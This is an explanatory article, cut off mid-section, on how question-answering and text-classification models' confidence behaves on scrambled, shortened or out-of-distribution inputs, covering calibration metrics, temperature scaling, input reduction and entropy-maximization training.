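# Calibrating question-answering models' confidence on corrupted or out-of-distribution inputs

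## Confidence, calibration and damaged inputs in question answering

In question answering, a computer program receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, often using a text that contains it. Most such programs are now neural networks, and with each answer they produce a number that one can read as confidence. People and other programs use that number to decide whether to act on an answer, check it or discard it. The number therefore matters most when the answer is wrong, and it is of little use if it stays high whatever the input.

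*Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) gives an example from American football. A passage reports that the Denver Broncos, champions of the American Football Conference (AFC), beat the Carolina Panthers, and the question is which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. When the words of both are shuffled, so that the question becomes "at represented NFL team the AFC 50 Which Bowl Super?", a human reader has little basis for an answer. Models answer more of these scrambled questions correctly than people do, and they often answer with high confidence.

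Whether a confident, correct answer to a scrambled question is a failing depends on how much of the evidence remains after scrambling, and on whether confidence should reflect the probability that the answer is correct or the quality of the text.

### How a model selects an answer from a passage

In extractive question answering, the model answers by selecting a span, a run of consecutive words, from a passage called the context that comes with the question. Most of the early experiments used SQuAD 1.1, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote its more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and marked each answer in the text.

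The same group defined the two scores that later work uses. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words found in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words found in the model's answer), averaged over all questions. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model selects "monsoon trough", exact match is 0, precision is 1, recall is 2/4 (ignoring "the") and F1 is 0.67. Both scores are usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

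Many of these experiments use BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). In pre-training, they selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, masked most of them, and had the network predict the originals, which requires no human labels. In fine-tuning, they trained it further on labelled examples of one task, adjusting all of its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. Fine-tuning took little compute by comparison, at most an hour per task on a single specialised processor. BERT-base, the smaller version, has 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

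The network turns the token at position i into a list of numbers, the vector Tᵢ. Fine-tuning adds two further vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at position i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the passage. This operation, the softmax, turns any list of raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The end probability has the same form with E in place of S. The model returns the span from i to j, with j no earlier than i, for which S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ is greatest. The product P(start = i) × P(end = j) can then serve as its confidence in that span.

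The model's probabilities sum to one over the words of whatever passage it receives, so when a passage contains no answer, all of the probability goes to wrong words. The training objective adds to the problem by rewarding higher probability on the correct start and end of the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can improve its training score further by becoming more confident about them.

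### Confidence in a written answer

Large language models write their answers one token at a time instead of pointing at a span. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three kinds of confidence in such models. Token confidence is the probability of the answer's own tokens. For an answer y of T tokens and an input x, it is

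p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yT | x, y₁, …, yT₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.65 and a length-normalized score of 0.87. Verbalized confidence is what the model states when prompted, such as "I am 80% sure". A model's behaviour can also indicate its confidence, as when it hedges or refuses to answer. Someone using a chatbot sees only the model's words, not its token probabilities.

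A model's stated confidence and its token probability can disagree about the same answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that in the ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude models of the time, stated confidence was usually closer to the real rate of right answers than token probability was, often with half the error. Other groups reached different conclusions, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer a reason. Using five open models and four datasets, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change clearly reversed which signal did better.

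Their result is directly relevant to damaged inputs, because corrupting a passage also changes the text before the answer. A report that a language model "became less confident" on shuffled text means little unless it specifies the kind of confidence measured and the prompt used. Another approach is to sample many answers from the model and count how many agree in meaning, which avoids reading token scores. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that models with only pre-training are well calibrated by a measure of this kind.

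### Three test conditions

Researchers test a model's confidence on three kinds of input: corrupted text from which a reader can still recover the answer, text that has lost the evidence for the answer, and intact questions from a dataset the model has not seen. A good model would behave differently on each kind.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, give typical examples of recoverable corruption. They replaced a quarter of the characters in a passage with lookalike symbols, replaced a quarter of the words with words that occur in similar contexts, or paraphrased sentences, always leaving the answer itself unchanged. An ideal model would give the same answer with nearly the same confidence. Some loss of confidence is right when an edit changes the meaning, as when word replacement turned "microscopic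 conservative forces" into "insects conservative troops". People who read a sample of 100 altered passages could not tell the character swaps from the original, but they judged that the meaning survived in only 83% of cases with paraphrasing and 65% with word replacement.

Other corruptions remove the evidence. Shinoda and colleagues deleted the question, deleted function words such as "the" and "which", or shuffled the words within each sentence, and asked people to answer. Human F1 is 91.2 on intact SQuAD questions, but it was 28.1 without function words, 10.8 with shuffled words and 0.1 with no question. When no usable evidence is left, an ideal extractive model would spread its probability evenly over the passage, or abstain if it can. When the researchers shuffled the order of whole sentences, people still scored 53.2. Much of the evidence had evidently survived, so an even spread would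 be the wrong target for that corruption.

One can also remove the evidence without damaging the language by pairing a question with a passage that does not answer it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced the standard dataset of this kind, SQuAD 2.0, which adds to SQuAD 53,775 questions whose paragraphs contain a plausible answer but not a correct one. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph never gives. A system gets full marks for abstaining on such a question and none for answering it. Devlin and colleagues let BERT abstain by adding one more position to the softmax, a marker at the front of the input that stands for "no answer". The model answers only if its best span outscores that position by a margin tuned on held-out questions.

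The label in SQuAD 2.0 records answerability, meaning whether the passage contains the answer. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that answerability is a different target from correctness, since a model can be given a passage that contains the answer and still get the question wrong. Large language models may also know the answer from training and need no passage. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that when no passage helps, a model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without any passages. It also holds that adding irrelevant passages to a useful one should not change the confidence. So the ideal confidence for a question without evidence is near zero if the task is strict extraction, but may rightly be high if the model can use what it learned in training.

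Questions from an unfamiliar dataset are undamaged, but the model does worse on them because their style, subject or source differs from its training examples. An ideal model would still answer those it can, and its confidence would fall only as far as its accuracy does. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) argue in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that abstaining on everything unfamiliar would be too cautious, because models get a fair share of such questions right.

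### Datasets for the unfamiliar condition

Most out-of-distribution questions in this research come from the MRQA 2019 shared task, a machine reading competition. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 English datasets to one extractive format, in which the answer to every question appears in the first 800 tokens of the passage. Ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets, and the final test used the other twelve. The winning system averaged an F1 of 72.5 on those twelve, 10.7 points above a BERT baseline.

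SQuAD is one of the competition's six training datasets. For NewsQA, crowdworkers wrote questions about CNN articles after seeing only the headline and a summary. TriviaQA pairs questions from trivia and quiz-league websites with Bing search results. SearchQA draws on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and uses Google snippets as passages. HotpotQA's questions require a reader to combine information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Natural Questions contains real Google search queries, with answers from Wikipedia pages. Kamath et al. and Shinoda et al. both fine-tuned models on SQuAD and used the other five datasets as out-of-distribution data, although the competition had used them for training.

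The twelve held-out datasets range more widely:

| Dataset | Questions | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | From biomedical experts | Abstracts of scientific articles |
| DROP | From crowdworkers, mostly about quantities | Wikipedia |
| DuoRC | From crowdworkers who read a different summary of the same film | Film plots |
| RACE | From English exams for high-school students in China | Exam texts |
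| RelationExtraction | From templates, such as "Where was x educated at?" | Wikipedia sentences |
| TextbookQA | From middle-school science lessons | Textbooks |
| BioProcess | From domain experts | A biology textbook |
| ComplexWebQuestions | From crowdworkers rephrasing multi-step database queries | Web snippets |
| MCTest | From crowdworkers | Children's stories, also by crowdworkers |
| QAMR | From crowdworkers, built around chosen words in a sentence | Wikipedia sentences |
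| QAST | From English native speakers, about names in a lecture | Transcripts of spoken lectures |
| TREC | Factual questions from retrieval contests of 1999 to 2002 | Wikipedia |

### Entropy

The probability of the top answer is one number out of a whole distribution. Entropy takes in all of it:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

High entropy in a model's start probabilities means low confidence. Entropy is in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose a model gives the four words of a passage start probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first word contributes 0.97 × 0.030 and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605, for a total entropy of about 0.17 nats. If the model instead gives each word 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four words.

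The maximum entropy for a passage of n words is ln n, so it grows with the length of the passage. To compare passages of different lengths, Wu and colleagues divide the entropy by this maximum, average the results for the start and end of the answer, and subtract the average from 1. If the start and end distributions are alike, the peaked distribution in the example gives a confidence of 0.88 and the even one gives 0.

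Entropy can also be part of the training objective. Feng and colleagues applied this method, called entropy maximization, to question answering in 2018. It trains the model to answer correctly on clean inputs and to spread probability evenly on corrupted ones.

### Calibration, ranking and abstention

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are right, whatever the value of p. With a finite set of answers nobody can check every value, so researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

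ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.9 and six are right, all ten fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.6, and the ECE is 0.3. Ten or fifteen bins are usual, and the number affects the ECE somewhat.

The Brier score skips the bins. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

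Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The same ten answers give six squared errors of 0.01 and four of 0.81, for a score of 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks answers:

AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and c⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, and a tie counts as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the task is to judge answerability, the two groups are answerable and unanswerable questions instead.

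How far these measures can diverge is clear from three ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers:

| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the six right ones, 0.1 on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The constant 0.6 has the best ECE, although it doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE toward zero, and experiments on unfamiliar datasets have had the same problem. The Brier score penalizes the constant because it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures only that separation and ignores calibration, so halving every confidence in the table wouldn't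 change the AUROC column.

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold γ. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system by its coverage and its selective risk. On a test set these are

coverage(γ) = (number of answers with cᵢ ≥ γ) / N

risk(γ) = (number of wrong answers with cᵢ ≥ γ) / (number of answers with cᵢ ≥ γ)

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as γ decreases. In the bottom row of the table, a threshold of 0.5 yields 60% coverage at zero risk. If confidence is constant, the system can only answer nothing or answer everything, with a risk of 40%. Kamath and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, or by the highest coverage a system can reach at a fixed accuracy such as 80%.

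This curve, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences. Calibration affects that order when the test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions. A model that is overconfident only on the unfamiliar ones will rank some of its mistakes there above correct answers to familiar questions, and no single threshold can reject those mistakes while keeping those correct answers.

### Temperature scaling

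The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score z by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The probability of option i becomes

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature T = 2, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.80 nats. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising a classifier's temperature always increases its entropy, and that no other linear rescaling of the scores leaves every prediction unchanged.

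Guo and colleagues choose T by maximizing the probability of the correct labels on held-out examples. Adjusting this single parameter cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. But their method assumes that the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution, and damaged inputs break that assumption. A temperature that suits clean SQuAD questions need not suit shuffled ones, and raising it enough to calibrate the shuffled ones makes the clean answers underconfident.

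### Measuring sensitivity to damage

Sensitivity is how much corrupting a model's input changes its output. Researchers measure it in four main ways. Here, x is the original input, x′ is the corrupted input, and ŷ is the model's answer to x.

- The fall in the probability of the original answer is p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′).
- The rise in entropy is H(Y | x′) − H(Y | x), where Y stands for all possible answers.
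- The share of predictions unchanged is the fraction of questions on which the model gives the same answer to x and x′.
- The fall in exact match or F1 is the score on clean inputs minus the score on corrupted ones.

Corruption can affect a model's answer, the probability of its original answer, and the entropy of its output distribution differently. Suppose corruption changes the distribution over four words from 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20. The answer stays the same, but its probability falls by 0.57 and the entropy rises by 1.16 nats. Suppose instead that the distribution becomes 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01. The model now gives a different answer, and the probability of the original answer falls to 0.01, but the entropy is unchanged. If an experiment reported only entropy, the model in the second case would appear insensitive to the corruption.

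Shinoda and colleagues tested BERT-base, after ordinary fine-tuning, on passages with their sentences in random order. Its F1 fell from 88.0 on clean questions to 83.9, while people lost 38 points on the same corruption. The model's entropy, summed over start and end, barely rose, from 1.38 to 1.43 nats. It was still getting most of the answers, so its steady confidence was largely justified by the standard of calibration. Its insensitivity to the shuffling may still be evidence that it ignores how the sentences connect, which is roughly how Shinoda and colleagues read it.

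Greater sensitivity to corruption is therefore a merit when the evidence is gone, but a defect when the answer is still recoverable. The measures cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to establish, preferably by asking people, whether the corrupted input still contains enough information to answer the question.

A model can also be poorly calibrated because its confidence is too low. A model that gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.1 and gets five right has an ECE of 0.4, which is worse than the 0.3 of a model that gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets six right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count both constant hedging and constant certainty as calibration failures. Spreading probability evenly across the answers is well calibrated only when the model is guessing, and models often do better than people on damaged text. With function words removed, BERT-base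 reached an F1 of 54.2, compared with 28.1 for human readers. Training it to show almost no confidence on such inputs would make it look more like a person, but it would be badly underconfident unless its accuracy also fell.

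## Raising entropy on questions cut down to a few words

Entropy maximization came to question answering from research on explaining neural networks. Predictions are often explained with a heatmap that colours each input word by its importance to the answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead deleted the words a model apparently didn't need and looked at what remained. If the importance scores were sound, this should have been the core of the question. Often it was a word or two of nonsense, and the model still gave the same answer about as confidently as before. The researchers then trained models to be uncertain about these shortened questions.

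They did this for three tasks. On SQuAD, they shortened the question and left the passage whole. On SNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, they shortened the second sentence. On VQA, a set of questions about images, they also shortened the question.

Their SQuAD model was the document reader from DrQA, a system that Chen, Fisch and colleagues introduced in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017). It predates BERT and uses LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words. The reader condenses the question into one vector, a weighted average of the vectors for its words. The weights always sum to one, so a single leftover word gets all the weight, and nothing in the average shows that the rest of the question is missing.

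### Input reduction

Let x be a question and f(y | x) the probability the model gives to its top answer y. The importance of word i is the fall in that probability when the word is removed:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where x₋ᵢ is the question without word i. Calculating this exactly takes one run of the model for every word. Feng and colleagues used a cheaper approximation based on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as each word's vector eᵢ changes:

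g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x)/∂eᵢ

The gradient-based score estimates how far the probability would fall if a word's vector shrank to zero. A single forward and backward pass computes it for all words at once. In the experiments, it selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

Input reduction then works as follows.

1. Record the model's answer to the full question.
2. Score every word and delete the one with the lowest importance.
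3. Run the model on the shortened question. If it selects exactly the same span, score the remaining words afresh and delete another.
4. If a deletion changes the answer, undo it and stop.

Always deleting the least important word can miss a shorter question that would keep the model's answer the same. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which tries several deletions at each step and carries several shortened versions forward. With L words left in a version, it tries deleting each of the max(1, min(5, L − 3)) least important ones, which is five words when the question has eight or more and one when it has four or fewer. The search preserves the model's original answer, whether right or wrong, without using the correct answer.

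In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla uses the money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction cuts the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still selects "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

Another example shows a whole path of deletions. The passage says where both the Panthers and the Broncos trained, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed is "Broncos", and without it a reader can't tell which team is meant. The model's start and end probabilities hardly change, from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88. They stay near 0.9 for several more deletions, but at the last question, "did practice Super ?", they are 0.40 and 0.50. Feng and colleagues describe confidence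 as high throughout this path, but it isn't high at the final step. The stopping rule requires only that the answer stay the same, so confidence can fall along the way. Across the SQuAD validation questions, confidence fell slightly while mean question length dropped to 2.27 words.

Input reduction searches for the few words of a question that suffice, and cutting a question without such a search does more damage. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0 and gave it only the beginning of each question. F1 fell from 75.6 to 36.4 with the first half of the question and to 22.8 with the first word. (With no question at all it was 49.5, mainly because the model did better on the unanswerable questions.) So the model usually needs most of the words.

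### Whether people can answer the reduced questions

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowdworkers and the reduced versions to another. On SQuAD, human F1 fell from 80.58 with the original questions to 31.72 with the reduced ones. On VQA, human accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. On SNLI, human accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% where the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 55.40% to 52.66% where the two were unrelated.

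They also showed workers each original input with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random to the same length, and asked which shortened version they preferred. On SQuAD, workers chose the input reduction version 53.70% of the time, close to chance.

The human scores support the claim that reduction removed most of the evidence, but they don't show that the model was miscalibrated. Every answer in the sample was right before reduction and, because of the stopping rule, right afterwards, so high confidence went with correct answers. This isn't evidence of good calibration either, because the procedure keeps only the shortened questions that preserve the answer. The experiment does establish that the model's confidence does not depend on the words a person would need to answer the question.

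Reduced inputs may also retain evidence that people use badly. When the researchers fed 150 reduced SNLI examples to a second network with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time. That much agreement would be surprising if the examples exploited only quirks of the first network. Both networks had probably learned some of the same regularities from the data, such as that a sentence containing "sleeping" tends to contradict its partner. Input reduction cut one question, about a passage on choosing a site for NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, to the single word "Where", which still narrows the possible answers. An even spread of probability is too cautious a target for such cases.

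### Earlier stopping and temperature scaling

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Stopping training sooner might reduce it, and would be simpler than designing a new training objective. Guo and colleagues had found that late in training a network's accuracy can keep improving while its probabilities get worse. On one set of images, test error fell from 29% to 27% while this happened. If that late phase caused the confident answers to nonsense, earlier versions of a model should not give them. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the DrQA reader after every pass through the training data, and the early versions gave similar results. They concluded that the objective needed to change.

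They rejected temperature scaling on theoretical grounds, without testing it. A single temperature applies to all inputs, so it can't target the reduced questions. Scaling also doesn't change the model's answers, so every shortened question that kept its original answer would still keep it. In the Tesla example, if there were only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence from 0.78 to 0.65 for the full question and from 0.91 to 0.76 for "did", so the nonsense question would still get the higher confidence. Later experiments with BERT-like models support the argument. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports that neither temperature scaling nor the other calibration methods tested improved the models' response to invalid inputs.

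### The training objective

The remedy of Feng and colleagues starts from a trained model. They ran input reduction on all the training examples and collected the results in a set X̃. Where the beam search found several equally short versions of a question, they kept them all. They then fine-tuned the model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum is the usual log-likelihood over the ordinary training examples. It grows as the model gives more probability to the correct answer y. The second sum is over the reduced examples x̃ in X̃, and H is the entropy of the model's output. This term includes no correct answer because the model should have no preference. The weight λ balances the two sums and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

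In practice they alternated between the terms, making two updates on batches of ordinary examples and then two on random batches of reduced ones. Each term had its own copy of Adam, an optimizer that divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying an objective by a constant therefore changes Adam's steps very little, so the tiny λ may have reduced the entropy term's effect much less than the formula suggests.

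Rewarding entropy was not new. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, had trained networks to minimize

−Σ log p(y | x) − β Σ H(p(· | x))

which has the same two ingredients but applies both to the same ordinary examples. Their aim was better accuracy on new data, on the theory that a network which puts all its probability on one option has overfitted. They tested the penalty on image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition, and not on question answering. It often helped a little. On handwritten digits the error was 1.17%, against 1.28% with dropout, a standard method for preventing overfitting. In translation it added nothing once dropout was in use.

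The effect of raising entropy depends on which inputs it is applied to. In the version of Pereyra and colleagues, the two terms of the loss conflict on every example. With two options and β = 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct option a probability of about 0.78, even when there is no doubt about the answer. Feng and colleagues train for certainty on clean questions and uncertainty on shortened ones, and a network that can tell the two apart can fully achieve both. Their method can therefore leave confidence on clean questions intact, although the objective does not guarantee this.

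### Results and the random control

| Task | Score on clean data, before → after | Mean length after input reduction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 words |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 words |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 words |

Feng and colleagues call all three scores accuracy, but the SQuAD score is probably F1, because Chen and colleagues report an exact match score of 69.5 and an F1 of 78.8 for the same reader. Either way, performance on clean data hardly changed.

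The second column comes from running input reduction again on the fine-tuned models. Reduction now stopped sooner, most clearly on SQuAD, because the answer changed after fewer deletions. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" had shrunk to "Who the defeat the" before fine-tuning, but now shrank only to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game". These were validation questions, so the models had not simply memorized which reduced questions should get low confidence.

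People also did better with the new reduced inputs. Human F1 on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, and accuracy on VQA rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. On SNLI, accuracy rose for two of the three labels but fell from 52.66% to 50.50% for unrelated sentences. Part of this gain comes from length, since longer questions are easier to answer whatever words they contain. Comparing the reduced questions with random deletions of equal length controls for this. On SQuAD, workers preferred the version from input reduction 62.75% of the time, up from 53.70%, but on VQA the preference barely changed, from 61.60% to 61.88%.

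Feng and colleagues tested whether the improvement depended on which words were deleted. A model might instead learn from any set of short questions that short means uncertain, or benefit merely from the extra fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on inputs with words deleted at random, matched in length to the ones from input reduction. This improved neither the scores on clean data nor the length at which input reduction stopped, so length alone can't explain the result. A plausible reason random deletion didn't help is that it seldom produces the questions on which the model is wrongly confident, so raising entropy there corrects little.

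One weakness of the control is that Feng and colleagues judged both kinds of training by input reduction, which had also generated the training examples for one of them. They did not test whether either model became less confident on other kinds of damage, such as shuffled words or a passage without the answer. Later researchers applied the objective to scrambled sentences and then to several kinds of corruption together.

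They also did not measure calibration error. They measured the score on clean data, the length of the remnants and the reactions of human readers. Without an ECE, Brier score or AUROC, one can't tell whether confidence on clean questions became more accurate, less accurate or stayed the same, because a model's probabilities can shift in either direction while its F1 stays at 78.

### Missing words and missing passages in large language models

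The experiments used small networks trained for a single task, and human readability may not be the right test of evidence for a large language model. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning the worked examples in a prompt until they look like gibberish can improve a model's performance. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied a procedure much like input reduction to worked examples of turning programming requests into logical formulas, deleting text as long as the output stayed the same. Across six open models, they could remove 65.3% of the characters on average; the models needed the labels and formulas but little of the prose. Neither result concerns confidence, but both suggest that text can look like gibberish to a person and still contain the information a model needs.

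At least some language models have remained overconfident when information is missing. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) wrote 243 quiz questions whose clues get easier from sentence to sentence. They held live matches between 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct). The models were overconfident early in the questions, when they had few clues, and people were generally better calibrated. The clues are intact sentences, so the test withholds information without producing nonsense.

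Whereas Feng and colleagues left the SQuAD passage whole, van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested GPT-4o-mini by keeping the question and shortening the passage in stages until none was left. He sampled ten answers each time and measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common one. In a subset of 148 questions, accuracy fell to 0.05 without the passage, while confidence was still 0.52. He had selected these questions partly because accuracy collapsed on them, so the size of the gap is not typical. Entropy over the ten answers followed the loss of accuracy more closely than confidence did, both in this subset and in the full sample of 400.

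But entropy failed on some questions too. When asked without the passage which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, GPT-4o-mini named the Denver Broncos every time, evidently from memory. When asked what AFC stands for, it consistently gave the name of the Asian football body. Both sets of answers had zero entropy, though only the second was wrong. The model was consistently wrong in 41 of the 400 cases.

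## Teaching classifiers to recognise scrambled text

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar applied the entropy objective of Feng and colleagues to a wider range of nonsense and compared it with two simpler remedies. Their paper, *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, deals with classifying text and not with answering questions. Shinoda and colleagues later carried the method into extractive question answering. The five datasets cover three tasks:

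- inference, where a model relates a second sentence (the hypothesis) to a first (the premise), in SNLI and the more varied MNLI
- paraphrase, where it judges whether two texts mean the same, in QQP (questions from the website Quora) and MRPC (sentences from the news)
- sentiment, where it labels phrases from film reviews positive or negative, in SST-2

The main model was RoBERTa-base, a version of BERT with an improved pre-training procedure. After fine-tuning, it labelled 87.31% of MNLI's validation examples correctly with an average confidence of 98.27%, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to the label it chooses. So it was already overconfident by about 11 points on clean text.

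### Nine destructive transformations

Gupta and colleagues wanted changes large enough to destroy the information a reader needs, and they built nine, in three families.

The first family changes word order. It sorts the words alphabetically, reverses them, shuffles them, or replaces one text of a pair with a sorted copy of the other. For example, sorting the MNLI hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." produces "and are bars boats close restaurants there to".

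The second family uses gradients, as input reduction does, to rank words by their importance to the model's prediction. One version deletes the least important words, another replaces them with random words, and a third overwrites them with important ones. A fourth replaces one text with a single important word from the other.

The third family has one member, which uses phrase-based machine translation, an older technique that joins short phrases. The system learns to turn one text in a pair into the other. Its output contains words that often appear with a particular label, but they don't form a coherent sentence.

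Crowdworkers judged the results to be invalid text. The researchers then gave workers 450 transformed inference examples, 50 for each transformation, and asked them to reconstruct the meaning as best they could and choose a label. The workers chose correctly 35% of the time, compared with 77% on the originals and about 33% expected from guessing among the three labels.

Expert readers can do better on shuffled words. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) gave two inference specialists 200 MNLI pairs in which no word kept its place. One labelled 58.1% correctly and the other 37.8%. Some evidence therefore survives shuffling, as the sentence about boats suggests, so "meaningless" is too strong for at least part of this test.

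### How many predictions survive

Agreement is the share of examples that get the same label before and after a transformation. If the transformed text carried no information, agreement should be near chance, which is 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. Gupta and colleagues found much higher figures:

| Dataset | Agreement, word order | Agreement, gradient-based | Agreement, translation | Average confidence, clean → transformed |
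|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 98.27% → 94.63% |
| SNLI | 80.1% | 69.2% | 65.6% | 98.38% → 92.46% |
| QQP | 89.3% | 81.6% | 72.5% | 98.89% → 98.78% |
| MRPC | 84.1% | 75.4% | not tested | 98.40% → 97.77% |
| SST-2 | 83.5% | 80.6% | 75.2% | 99.75% → 99.13% |

Sorting the words in MNLI hypotheses alphabetically left 79.1% of the predictions unchanged, at a confidence of about 95%. Other networks behaved similarly. Averaged over the transformations, agreement on MNLI was 67.1% for BERT-base, 69.0% for the larger BERT and 75.8% for an LSTM, which reads words in sequence and so might have been more sensitive to their order.

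Agreement differs from accuracy because it also counts wrong labels that sorting leaves unchanged. RoBERTa mislabelled 12.7% of the clean MNLI examples, so even if all those errors survived sorting, at least 66% of the sorted pairs still got the correct label. A confidence of 95% is probably too high for these pairs, but an even spread of 33% per label would be much too low.

The researchers also trained RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and tested it on clean ones. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.56%, less than three points below the ordinary model's. They conclude that such models rely on spurious correlations in the training data. The result also fits a less damning explanation. The words in these sentences may often be enough to determine the label, so a model can do well without learning much more.

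Insensitivity to word order persists in models newer than the BERT family. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words of written-out solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and gave the shuffled solutions to current reasoning models. Accuracy was still between 62% and 90%, but it was under 3% when random words replaced the original ones.

### Calibration methods that leave the problem in place

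The models are overconfident on clean text too, so ordinary calibration might fix their overconfidence on both clean and scrambled text. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods, none of which uses scrambled text.

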